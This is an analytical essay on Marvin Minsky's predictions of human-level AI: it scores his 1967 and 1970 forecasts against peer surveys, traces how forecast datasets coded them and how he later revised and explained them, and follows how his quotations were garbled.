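Minsky said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". If he meant his own lifetime, the deadline was 24 January 2016, when he died aged 88. Three days later Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional at Go, a board game that computers had taken much longer to master than chess. AlphaGo could only play Go. Other systems of the time could label photographs or answer simple spoken questions, but none came close to a person's general intelligence.

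The event did not happen in time, but Minsky had only called it possible. He introduced the remark by saying he was "very optimistic about the eventual outcome", so he probably gave it more than a very small chance, and 30 percent is a reasonable guess.

"Our" may also have included the audience. A student who was 20 at the lecture would be 85 in 2026, and many people that age are still alive, so on that reading the remark has not yet been proven wrong.

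### Working out the scores

The Brier score is a standard measure of accuracy for forecasts stated as probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who gives every event a 50 percent chance always scores 0.25.

If "I am convinced" means 90 percent, the 1967 forecast scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81, which is more than three times as bad as the coin toss. The table also shows Minsky's average score over several statements, assuming that he gave the 1961 remark a 30 percent chance, which scores 0.09, and that he was as sure of the *Life* quotation as of the 1967 forecast.

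| Meaning of "convinced" | 1967 forecast alone | Average of 1961 and 1967 | Average with the *Life* quotation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Even without the disputed quotation, Minsky does worse than a coin toss in every row. Including it worsens his average by 0.07 to 0.13. Giving it only 15 percent weight, to reflect a 15 percent chance that Darrach reported it accurately, raises the average at 90 percent confidence from 0.45 to 0.48.

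These averages depend heavily on a guess about the word "may". If the 1961 remark is left out as too vague to score, the two remaining forecasts get the same score, so the average is the same with or without the quotation.

A second failed forecast would strengthen the case that Minsky was overconfident. A forecaster who is 90 percent sure should be wrong one time in ten, so a single miss is weak evidence. Two misses would happen by chance only one time in a hundred if the forecasts were independent. Minsky's forecasts were not independent, since both were about nearly the same event, but a second confident failure would still make bad luck a much less plausible explanation.

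The Brier score also ignores lateness, so a forecast that misses by a year scores the same as one that misses by a century. If we generously assume that the predicted machines arrived in 2026, they came 59 years after the textbook, two to three times as long as Minsky had allowed. They came 56 years after the *Life* article, which is seven times the longest wait in the quotation and almost nineteen times the shortest. Without the quotation, Minsky was too early by only a factor of two or three, a much more ordinary mistake.

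### What other computer scientists expected

A coin toss is a crude standard, because people in 1967 could hold positions between certainty and having no view. The 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists is a better one. Michie (1973) reported it in *Nature*, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, with almost no detail about the method. According to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that studies AI forecasts, it is unclear even whether Michie ran the poll himself.

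The question was how many years would pass before computers showed intelligence at the adult human level, and the possible answers seem to have been 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50. Twenty-seven percent expected it within 20 years, 42 percent thought it would take more than 50, and Muehlhauser's figures put 32 percent in between.

Müller and Bostrom reprint the results for the five answers as 0, 1, 17, 19 and 25 percent. These add up to only 62, so they are probably counts of people. If so, 18 of 62 respondents, or 29 percent, expected such computers within 20 years, which is close to Muehlhauser's figure.

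Twenty years from 1972 and twenty-five years from Minsky's textbook both end in 1992. At least seven in ten of the people polled thought that human-level machines would take longer than that. A forecaster who used the 27 percent as a probability would have had a Brier score of 0.07, about a tenth of Minsky's at 90 percent confidence. The comparison is rough because a share of respondents is not a probability, and nobody seems to have asked them how sure they were.

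The comparison is only rough, because the respondents had seen five more years of slow progress than Minsky had in 1967 and were asked about adult human intelligence, a stricter standard than machines entering most "compartments of intellect". People who volunteer public forecasts also tend to be bolder than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* finds that surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Herbert Simon and I.J. Good made public forecasts as bold as Minsky's, so he was typical of the few who made such forecasts, but probably not of the field.

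The poll gives much less support to the *Life* quotation. No respondent chose five years, and one chose ten. If Minsky really expected a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years, almost none of the respondents agreed with him two years later.

His peers were not especially good forecasters either. Their median answer was fifty years, or 2022, and no machine had reached adult human intelligence by then. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was a longer wait than the median in almost every survey since, so early computer scientists were not all wild optimists. She adds that people who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty because the survey offered no intermediate option. The 42 percent who said more than fifty years were the only respondents who clearly avoided a mistake, but their answer set no latest date.

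### How the forecast collections treat Minsky

Most statistics about old AI forecasts come from one collection, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that 95 of the collection's 257 predictions could be read as giving a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, which he called the "median".

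In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong took the midpoint, rounded down, when a forecaster gave a range. If someone predicted a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date without adjusting it. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the forecaster meant a range or an end date.

"Within a generation" is exactly that kind of phrase. The choice matters a great deal, as applying both readings to Minsky shows.

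| Statement | Coded as a range | Coded as an end date |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 forecast, generation of 20 years | 1977 | 1987 |
| 1967 forecast, generation of 25 years | 1979 | 1992 |
| 1967 forecast, generation of 30 years | 1982 | 1997 |
| *Life* quotation | 1975 | 1978 |

The midpoint is a strange choice for the 1967 forecast because Minsky gave a deadline, and nothing in his sentence suggests that he thought 1979 the most likely year. AI Impacts similarly objects that people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the midpoint rule could put their forecasts fifty years apart.

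The coding also affects whether Minsky's forecast seems to fit the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke and found that 21 of 62 expert forecasts gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Minsky's forecast of a generation, taken as 20 or 25 years, falls in that range if the end of the generation is coded as the predicted date, but not if the midpoint, 10 or 12 years ahead, is used.

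"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" tested the idea that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Minsky's 1967 deadline of one generation would have come when he was between 59 and 70, so it could fit the pattern only if a generation is long.

AI Impacts later recoded the collection, replacing each midpoint with the date by which the forecaster seemed to think AI more likely than not. For the 1967 forecast that would be the end of the generation, which is closer to what Minsky wrote. But the rule treats "I am convinced" the same as any probability above 50 percent, so it ignores the confidence that makes his score so bad. AI Impacts also removed forecasts made by the same person less than ten years apart. Minsky's statements of 1961, 1967 and 1970 all fall within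 ten years, so at most one should remain, and his measured error depends heavily on which one.

Both schemes assume that the forecasters were predicting the same thing. Grace (2015) doubts this in *Update on all the AI predictions*, because by human-level AI some people mean a near-perfect copy of a human, and others mean a program that can do a human's job more cheaply. A world with a different program for each kind of mental work would satisfy Minsky's sentence, but it might contain nothing that other forecasters would call human-level AI.

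The collection also leaves out most of the doubters. Armstrong (2012), in *AI timeline predictions*, reports that it contains no forecast of more than fifty years from before the 1990s. Of the computer scientists polled in 1972, 42 percent gave such a forecast, but their answers are missing because Armstrong counted each survey as one forecast and used its median. People who thought AI was impossible are also missing, because they gave no date.

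The best-known conclusion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper was that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a spreadsheet mistake, and Sotala (2016) agreed in his own post of the same title. The paper therefore cannot show that Minsky's expertise was no use in forecasting.

The recoded collection suggests that the earliest forecasters were unusually hopeful. All six of its very early forecasts were shorter than the overall median of 30 years. The chance of that happening at random is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6 percent. But six forecasts is a very small sample, especially since the people who searched for them were likely to find the famous ones first.

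### The 1967 sentence in December 2026

RAND published Dreyfus's attack on the field in 1965. In 2026 it released a study of AI forecasting that was mostly written by language models. No program could have written a usable page of it in 1997. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that three models drafted the text while human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

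Machines have advanced most in programming and mathematics. Programmers now leave much of their coding to AI systems. As early as July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The contest is for the world's best school pupils, and a typical adult would probably solve none of the problems.

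Researchers now struggle to write tests that machines do not soon pass. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, often stop being useful within two years because the best systems score close to the maximum. Some of this progress is less impressive than it looks, because questions from widely used tests have turned up in the systems' training data.

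The first half of Minsky's sentence, that few whole compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, is now close to true, and perhaps fully true. Machines can write, translate, program, prove theorems, play games and answer questions on almost any subject at least as well as a typical person. Their main remaining weakness is reliability, which is one reason the RAND study needed people to check its facts.

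Whether the problem of artificial intelligence is "substantially solved" is more debatable. In a large 2023 survey of experts cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. That standard is much stricter than Minsky's. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should rethink their longer timelines once AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks by itself. They also report that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expect machines capable of most economically valuable work within one to four years.

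In 2006, many experts were far more cautious than Minsky had been. Müller and Bostrom reproduce a poll taken that year at a Dartmouth conference marking fifty years since the original workshop. Of the 123 people asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 50 said it would take more than fifty years and another 50 said never. Nobody can call those answers wrong yet, but they look much less likely to be right than they did in 2006.

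The five *Life* tests give a more mixed result, because two of them may need a body. Language models pass the Shakespeare and joke tests. They can explain why Cordelia refuses to flatter King Lear, which takes the same understanding of motives that Minsky and Papert wanted for the fox and the crow, and they can make up a joke, though often not a very good one. They pass the office politics test only partly, at best. A model can suggest what a jealous colleague is up to and draft a tactful reply, but holding one's own in an office for months, among people who remember old favours and grudges, is much harder.

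A current model can easily have a verbal fight, but a physical one would require a robot body. So would greasing a car, which involves finding small fittings in a dirty, cramped space. Human mechanics still do that work, so greasing a car is the test that machines most clearly fail among the five.

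## How did Minsky change his forecasts, and how did he explain the delay?

By 1982 Minsky no longer expected human-level machine intelligence within a generation, and wrote that it would take "a long time". His later estimates ranged from a few years to a few centuries. He blamed the delay mainly on other researchers, who in his view had given up on common-sense knowledge and relied on one narrow method after another. He was largely right about expert systems, but the first programs to show broad common sense were large neural networks trained on text, an approach he distrusted.

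### Frames

Minsky's first answer to the common-sense problem was the frame, which he described in a 1974 memo, *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. A frame holds knowledge about a familiar kind of situation, such as a living room or a child's birthday party. It has slots for the details that vary, and each slot has a default value to assume until something contradicts it. The party frame, for example, has a slot for food, with cake and ice cream as the default.

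In one of his examples, Jane has an invitation to Jack's birthday party and wonders if he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, but it makes no sound. Readers understand that Jane can't afford a present, though the story doesn't mention presents, money or buying. A program with a party frame could put the kite in the frame's empty slot for a present. The frame would also contain the fact that guests usually buy presents, and the program could use a second frame, for piggy banks, to interpret the silence.

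Defaults also helped with exceptions. In ordinary logic, "all birds fly" is false if a single penguin exists, and a program given both statements can prove anything. A bird frame can have flying as a default, which the penguin frame overrides. McCarthy agreed that machines needed common-sense knowledge but wanted to express it in logic, and spent some thirty years trying to make logic allow exceptions. In about 1990, Minsky told WGBH, Boston's public broadcaster, that McCarthy liked to get things settled because a good theorem "lasts a lifetime". Minsky thought frames were more lifelike, and that theorists could tidy them up later.

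Frames became a standard tool, but they did not solve the hardest part of the problem. People still had to write each frame, and a program with thousands of them needed a way to find the right one. Minsky acknowledged that his memo raised more questions than it answered.

### McCarthy's doubts in 1976

Two years later Minsky wrote a paper, partly a history of AI, for a study of the future of computing, apparently the one MIT Press published in 1979 as *The Computer Age*. McCarthy commented on a draft in September 1976. He thought Minsky had the events right but was "somewhat doubtful about the picture of steady progress". He wrote that researchers had solved every problem only "in miniature versions" and had not produced a convincing theory. He expected that they would have to solve the same problems again once they had convincing theories.

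This was a serious objection to Minsky's 1967 forecast, which he had based on a list of what machines were beginning to do. If miniature solutions have to be thrown away, a longer list doesn't mean the goal is closer.

McCarthy wasn't discouraged, because he considered this normal for such a difficult science. But he had already written in a 1974 draft that nobody could estimate how far off human-level intelligence was, since it almost certainly required conceptual breakthroughs. He also told Minsky that Minsky had promised to discuss the problems and promises of AI but had mostly reported the opinions of science fiction writers. McCarthy thought these writers were poor guides, because a story needs a conflict between near equals and a hero whose actions decide the outcome.

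### When he expected success

By 1981 Minsky was quoting McCarthy's range of four to four hundred years. The following year, in "Why People Think Computers Can't", he wrote that it would be "a long time" before people knew enough about common-sense reasoning to make machines as smart as themselves, and that "future generations" would choose whether to build machines better than people. The forecast in his 1967 textbook still had between five and fifteen years left to come true. He didn't mention it, but he had evidently stopped believing it.

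He was more specific in about 1990, when he told WGBH that by 2000 or 2010 a desktop computer would perform ten billion operations a second, and that he wouldn't be surprised if this was enough to do everything a human brain does. Suitable software might take another "ten or twenty years", or perhaps less. That puts human-level machine intelligence between 2010 and 2030. He added that ten or twenty years was a blink in evolutionary time, so nobody should worry about the exact day.

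In a television interview from around the same time, Minsky gave a very different figure. He guessed that the brain contains about 400 specialised kinds of computer. He said researchers had made some wonderful discovery every year, but if there were 400 important functions to understand, the work might take 400 years, and in that case he ought to be working on extending human life.

*Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky's essay of October 1994, makes bold predictions but gives no date for human-level machines. Minsky predicted that people would "eventually" replace their whole brains with artificial ones, using machinery built at the scale of molecules. He also imagined artificial "mind children" that thought a million times faster than people and could do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

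| Date | What Minsky said about timing | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | four to 400 years, quoting McCarthy | 1985–2381 |
| 1982 | "a long time" | none |
| about 1990 | ten or twenty years after fast enough desktop computers | 2010–2030 |
| about 1990 | perhaps 400 years | about 2390 |
| 1994 | "eventually" | none |
| 2007 | three to five years, with five good programmers | none unless somebody hired them |
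| 2010 | "the near future", or perhaps two generations | up to 2050–2070 |

Minsky's range of 2010 to 2030 is the only forecast in the table that is both narrow and unconditional, and it looks like his best. Machines can now do most kinds of mental work at least as well as a typical person, and the period has four years left. But it would be generous to give him full credit, because the forecast was a passing remark and he gave someone else a date centuries later.

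In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, the journalist John Horgan (2026) recalls that before he met Minsky in May 1993, a former associate of Minsky's begged him not to exploit Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and to use only what Minsky would say three times. By that rule, none of the dates Minsky gave after 1970 counts for much.

But the spread had some logic, because Minsky still believed in the threshold from his 1966 article, beyond which a machine could improve itself. He told WGBH that Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s, which learned from experience, got better if it played good opponents and worse if it played bad ones. A machine above the threshold would detect that it was getting worse and turn its learning off. If progress is slow up to the threshold and very fast afterwards, someone who can't tell how far away the threshold is might reasonably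 say either ten years or 400.

Minsky was less reliable about what he had expected. He told WGBH that he "never tended to think in terms of how long things would take", which is hard to reconcile with a forecast with a deadline. His memory was better in November 2010, when NOVA's interviewer suggested that the researchers at Dartmouth had expected true artificial intelligence in ten or fifteen years. Minsky replied that it was more like "30 or 40 years". Counted from 1956, that is 1986 to 1996, almost exactly the period covered by the 1967 forecast. He said he still thought it could have happened.

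### How hard he thought the problem was

The best-known sign that Minsky had changed his mind is his 1982 remark that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". American Heritage (2001) quotes him as "admitting" this, but doesn't say where he said it. The quotation comes from Gina Kolata's news report in *Science* of 24 September 1982, about how computers might acquire common sense.

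Minsky's later admission that intelligence was a hard problem was less of a reversal than it might appear. He told the physicist Jeremy Bernstein, who profiled him for the *New Yorker* in 1981, that as a student he had seen only three interesting problems in science. Genetics might not be profound, physics seemed "profound and solvable", and intelligence seemed "hopelessly profound". In 1967 he seems to have believed that the problem was very hard and still expected it to be solved soon.

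Minsky did change his mind about where the difficulty lay. In the 1982 essay he argued that "it can be harder to be a novice than to be an expert". SAINT, the calculus program, had needed only about a hundred facts, whereas a child building a house out of blocks has to combine knowledge of shape, colour, space, time, balance, speed and much else. He explained in Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense* that proving theorems in geometry was easy for an early program because the subject depends on only a few simple assumptions.

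Around 1990, Minsky told WGBH that talking to a four-year-old might take a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge, a thousand times as many as the calculus program SAINT had. He also offered an evolutionary explanation for why the abilities that people find effortless are the hardest to program. It took about 400 million years to get from the first animals with backbones to the chimpanzee, but only four or five million to get from there to humans. On this view, seeing, moving and dealing with others developed over a very long time, while chess and calculus are recent additions.

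His estimate of how much knowledge common sense requires also grew. In 1970 he and Papert thought that fewer than a million statements might be enough. In the WGBH interview he suspected that the knowledge everyone shares came to about ten million items. In a 2007 interview with Discover he spoke of perhaps 50 million "little anecdotes or entries", along with "some unknown system" for finding the five or ten most relevant to a situation. The last figure is at least fifty times the first, but the units differ, so the figures don't give a growth rate.

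In 2010 Minsky told NOVA, "I don't think it's so hard", referring to the design of an intelligent machine. In his books *The Society of Mind* (1986) and *The Emotion Machine* (2006), he proposed that a mind is a collection of many different methods, with managers that decide which one to use. About 1990 he had already said that coordinating six or ten ways of representing knowledge was not "a very hard problem" and that for some reason no one worked on it. But if no one had worked on it, he couldn't have known how hard it was. He had made the same mistake in 1961, when he guessed how intelligent an IBM 704 could become with a program that no one had written.

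### The warning of 1984

Expert systems were becoming a business in the early 1980s, and many people credit Minsky with predicting the crash that followed. According to an archived copy of the Wikipedia article *AI winter*, he and Roger Schank of Yale warned businesses at the American AI association's 1984 meeting that enthusiasm was out of control.

Schank certainly gave this warning, in a panel discussion published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Minsky is not among the six panellists in the transcript. His name comes up once, when the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop mentions that he and Minsky had been at a seminar run by Isaac Asimov earlier that week. Minsky could have been in the audience, since most of the people who asked questions are anonymous, but the editors did identify McCarthy when he spoke from the floor. Minsky may have given a similar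 warning elsewhere at the meeting, but there is no good evidence that he gave it on this panel.

Minsky would probably have agreed with most of what Schank said. Schank complained that fewer people were working on the hard problems and more were building applications. He also recalled that ten years earlier Eugene Charniak, who had worked on children's stories at MIT, had warned him that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought ten years would be enough to do what he had promised. Now he admitted that he hadn't done it and might not manage it in fifty.

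Minsky rarely cited his own judgement as a cause of the delay. He came closest in the WGBH interview, where he called it "a big surprise" that the things children do were so much harder to program than the things experts do.

### Whom he blamed

Minsky's explanation for the delay hardly changed from 1990 until his death. He said that AI had made good progress for its first two or three decades, but that researchers then stopped trying to give machines common sense, and each group tried to perfect a single method that it hoped would solve everything.

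The idea went back to the laboratory's work on vision in the late 1960s. Several people had written programs to find toy blocks in a picture. One program might find three blocks out of ten and another five, but they found different ones. Minsky and Papert decided to combine several fairly good programs instead of continuing to look for the best one.

If five programs each find half the blocks and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five miss a given block is (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent. But programs also report blocks that aren't there, so a manager has to determine which program to trust in each case. Minsky thought this manager was the real research problem, and he told WGBH that he was "very disappointed" in his colleagues for ignoring it.

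Minsky blamed the delay on different things at different times. Around 1990 he said the field had become "addicted" to its success with expert systems. In 1993 he told Horgan that AI suffered from "physics envy", the wish to reduce the brain to a few simple formulas. He also blamed what he called "the investment principle", people's tendency to keep doing what they have learned to do well. He said he didn't consider the laboratory he had founded "a serious research institution at the moment".

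In a 2001 talk at the Game Developers Conference, Minsky discussed why there was still no computer like HAL. He said he believed that people could have built one by then, but argued that common-sense reasoning had made little progress since the mid-1970s. He criticised logic, neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that try random variations on a solution and keep the best ones). Forty thousand people had registered for a conference on neural networks, he said, but he could find only six or seven in the world who worked on common-sense reasoning with several kinds of representation. Techdirt's *Where's HAL?* (2001) recommended the recording of the talk, particularly for his comments on genetic algorithms.

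Two years later, *Wired* reported that he had called AI "brain-dead since the 1970s" in a speech. He said the worst fad was building "stupid little robots", because graduate students wasted years soldering and repairing them instead of making them smart.

Minsky was milder in a talk from about the same time. In The Understanding Group's *Marvin Minsky at TEDMED3*, he said there was "nothing wrong with neural networks" and that they could solve some kinds of problem but not others. He objected to relying on them alone.

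Minsky also blamed funding. He told Discover that government agencies now wanted to know exactly what a researcher would do each month, whereas they had once funded people rather than proposals. He recalled that when he spent a summer at Bell Laboratories, his colleagues claimed to refuse any project that would take less than 40 years. By 2007, he said, the country had no such laboratories left. He told NOVA that the universities had also filled up, partly because professors were living longer, so his later students couldn't find academic jobs. In notes for an April 2008 talk, *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?*, he wrote that AI researchers hid their programs' limitations to keep their investors, whereas a physicist could win a Nobel Prize for finding what was wrong with a theory.

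Which of these explanations is plausible depends on when progress stopped, and Minsky gave different dates. In 2001 he said it had stopped in the mid-1970s. In *Developing ideas of intelligence in the 1960s*, recorded in January 2011, he said that talented students had kept making progress until "the middle 1980s". If progress stopped in the mid-1970s, cuts in military funding are a plausible cause, but the expert systems boom came too late to be one. If it stopped in the mid-1980s, money can't have been the main problem. Schank told the 1984 panel that an ARPA representative had complained to him of having more research money than researchers to spend it on.

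### Where the diagnosis holds up

The best evidence for Minsky's diagnosis is the way expert systems failed. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1983) discussed MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of dehydration long before then. MYCIN had good rules about bacteria and drugs, but it did not represent the patient as a person to whom things happen over time.

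McCarthy noted that the program could still be useful, since a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well. But this made it a tool for people who already had common sense. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built the kind of small robots that Minsky disliked, agreed that expert systems had not lived up to expectations, though he wrote that they had been "mildly successful" in industry.

Minsky was also right that common sense remained unsolved for a very long time. In 2015, the year before he died, specialists were still asking how a computer could know that Prince William was taller than his baby son, or that nobody can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. The New Yorker's *Can Computers Learn Common Sense?* gives another example from the computer scientist Yejin Choi, the news headline "CHEESEBURGER STABBING". People see at once that a cheeseburger probably didn't stab anyone, although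 the grammar allows that reading.

As late as 2020, the evidence still seemed to support him. Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (2020) describes how the researcher Gary Marcus tested GPT-2, a neural network trained to continue text. He typed that someone had stacked kindling and logs in a fireplace and dropped in some matches, then had the program complete a statement of what this would start. GPT-2 produced "ick". Choi's group did better by taking a neural network that had learned from ordinary text and training it further on collections of everyday facts.

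ConceptNet, one of the two collections that Choi's group used, included facts from Open Mind Common Sense, a project that Minsky's student Push Singh had helped start at MIT in 1999. The project asked the public to type in facts that everyone knows. For a short time, it looked as if progress would come from combining different methods, as Minsky had advised.

### Where it fails

Larger neural networks soon no longer needed the lists of facts. A language model starts with random numbers and is trained on a vast amount of text. At each step it estimates how likely every possible next word or fragment is, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the one that actually comes next more likely. After enough adjustments, the largest models could answer Minsky's question about pulling and pushing a string and explain the answer, even though nobody had written a frame for string.

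This contradicts Minsky's most definite claims about method. He told Discover in 2007 that a neural network "can't do logical reasoning" because, if it calculates probabilities, it can't understand what the numbers mean. Yet neural networks reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. He told NOVA in 2010 that intelligence would not "evolve from any particular program" without a good architecture. But language models did develop from one kind of program, with one simple training goal, as it was made much bigger.

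Minsky gave an easier test in the notes for his 2008 talk, where he wrote that no program could tell a dog from a cat. By early 2014, the winner of a public contest had used a neural network trained on examples to label photographs of cats and dogs with about 99 percent accuracy.

Minsky also tended to discount the successes of neural networks. When WGBH asked him about a network that had learned to pronounce written words, he said this probably showed that the problem "was easier than they thought". His complaint was partly fair, because nobody had a theory of how hard such problems were, and researchers seldom published their failures. But if he took every success as a sign that the problem was easy, no success could count in favour of the method.

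Minsky's advice could have made the delay longer. He wanted researchers to work on common-sense reasoning instead of neural networks and statistics, but people who ignored him developed the methods that eventually worked. They did much of this work in big company laboratories, such as Google's, a kind of institution he thought had disappeared.

Cyc is the main test of the opposite strategy, and its results were limited. Minsky told WGBH that Cyc was "disabled in the most profound sense" because it couldn't learn, and that he wanted to see ten such projects rather than one. In 2007 he added that it lacked the sort of answers a three-year-old needs, such as why people want to stay dry in the rain but get wet in the shower.

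Minsky's criticisms of Cyc were good, but they also meant that its failure couldn't count against his theory, since he could always say that a different common-sense project would have worked. Douglas Lenat, who ran Cyc, thought that common sense required tens of millions of unspoken rules and the ability to reason from them. Communications of the ACM reported that this combination was "still largely unrealized", even after the recent successes of machine learning.

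The biggest omission from Minsky's explanation is computing power. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. The desktop computer that he thought might be enough for a human mind would perform 10^10 operations a second, so it would have needed about a million years to train GPT-3. Nobody could have built such a system in 1990, however many people had worked on it, and there was not enough digital text to train it on. A cleverer design might need far less computing, as Minsky believed, but no one has found one.

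A defender of Minsky could say that current systems resemble his theory more than they first appear to. A language model can try one line of reasoning, drop it and try another, or hand part of a problem to a calculator or a proof checker. The network may also contain many separate mechanisms that researchers have not identified. If so, Minsky could be right that a mind needs many methods and managers, even if he was wrong that people would have to design them. That would be a success for his theory of the mind, but his explanation of the delay was about what researchers should have been building.

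### Forecasts with conditions attached

Minsky made his most precise late forecast in 2007. He told *Discover* that he wanted to hire programmers to build the machine described in *The Emotion Machine*, which would switch between ways of thinking and learn about its own thinking. If he had five good programmers, he said, "I think I could build it in three to five years."

Minsky didn't quite say that this machine would be as intelligent as a person, although his next answer was about machines as smart as people or smarter. A careless reporter could easily have turned the two answers into a prediction of human-level intelligence in three to five years. This makes it a little more believable that Darrach left out a similar condition in 1970, but the evidence is weak because the two interviews were 37 years apart.

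In 2010 Minsky attached vaguer conditions to his forecast. He said researchers were each improving one method, and somebody might combine the methods in the near future, or perhaps in two generations. When NOVA asked him when true AI would arrive, he answered that everything depended on "the future of the economy".

Minsky's forecast depended on his hiring the programmers, and as far as anyone knows he never got them, so it can't be judged right or wrong. It would have been wrong if he had hired them in 2007 and had nothing to show by 2012. People who run forecasting contests normally cancel a question when its condition isn't met.

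A conditional forecast is more useful if the forecaster also estimates how likely the condition is. Suppose Minsky gave himself an 80 percent chance of success if he got the programmers, and a 10 percent chance of getting them. His chance of success by that route would then be 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 percent. Someone who hears only "three to five years" may think the machine is close, while the speaker privately expects it will never be built.

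A sponsor could have tested the claim quite cheaply. Five programmers working for three to five years at $200,000 a year each would have cost $3 million to $5 million, and their 15 to 25 person-years would have been a small fraction of the labour that went into Cyc. Minsky and the sponsor would have had to agree beforehand what the machine must do, such as answering questions about the stories in a first-grade reader, which he said no machine could do in 2007. Otherwise he could have explained a failure by saying the programmers weren't good enough. John Pierce had met the same difficulty in 1961, when Minsky bet on what a "properly programmed" computer could do.

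The design had one small trial, EM-ONE, a program that Singh built for his 2005 doctoral thesis from the ideas that went into *The Emotion Machine*. In a simulated world, two characters tried to put together a table, misunderstood each other and corrected their mistakes. The program could reason about objects, about what the other character wanted and about its own errors. Minsky had asked for this mixture of abilities, but the program worked only in a micro-world, with knowledge that Singh had written by hand. Singh died in 2006, before he could find out whether the design would work on anything larger.

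## What do people now use the two quotations to prove?

People quote Minsky to argue that experts' predictions that human-level AI will arrive soon deserve little trust, that early researchers made such predictions to win funding, or that success always seems about twenty years away. His record gives modest support to the first claim and almost none to the second, and surveys of experts contradict the third. Many people who quote him use shortened or garbled versions of his words.

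### How the quotations changed

Most writers cut the middle of the 1967 forecast, where Minsky said he was "convinced" and that "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, marks the cut with an ellipsis but turns "the problem" into "the problems". American Heritage printed the shortened sentence in 2001 with no ellipsis. Booß-Bavnbek (2013), in *On the difficulties of acquiring mathematical experience*, has "will substantially be solved" instead of "will be substantially solved", and so does *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an appendix to an online course. The slip is easy to make, but two writers who share it probably copied from a secondary source rather than from Minsky's textbook.

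People usually quote the *Life* prediction without mentioning Minsky's denial. *This week in The History of AI*, a post on the website AIWS.net, presents it as a plain statement to a journalist and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". *The Ghost in the Goalpost*, a blog post about current forecasts, says Minsky told *Life* in 1967 that the machine would come in three to eight years, which combines the textbook's date with the magazine's wording.

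*American Heritage* went further, quoting Minsky as saying, "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets." This looks like a garbled version of the remark in *Life* that computers, with luck, "might decide to keep us as pets". The original gave no date for this and said it might happen, while the later version says it won't. *American Heritage* also dates Terry Winograd's program for moving blocks to 1965, about five years too early, so the writer probably wasn't checking details closely.

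Statistics on AI predictions also include the disputed forecast. Armstrong and Sotala cite Darrach's article as an example of someone claiming that AI was "just around the corner". Grace noticed that their collection lists Darrach himself under forecasts that rest on "expert authority". Darrach was a journalist, and Minsky, the expert he quoted, said Darrach had made the forecast up.

People can keep repeating a mistaken finding, just as they can a mistaken quotation. Armstrong and Sotala had concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, but in 2016 they accepted that a spreadsheet error had caused this result. Researchers at Google DeepMind still repeated the conclusion in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), as did Sarma and colleagues in 2026.

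### Do experts' short forecasts deserve little trust?

Mitchell argues that AI goes through "springs" of optimism and "winters" of disappointment, and that overconfident predictions are as old as the field. She lists Minsky's 1967 forecast with three others. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1961 Claude Shannon expected something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" within 10 or 15 years.

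Mitchell blames such forecasts on mistaken intuitions about intelligence. One is the belief that any success on a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, which is close to Minsky's argument in 1967. Another is the belief that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. She quotes Minsky against this second belief, because he later explained the field's troubles by saying that "easy things are hard".

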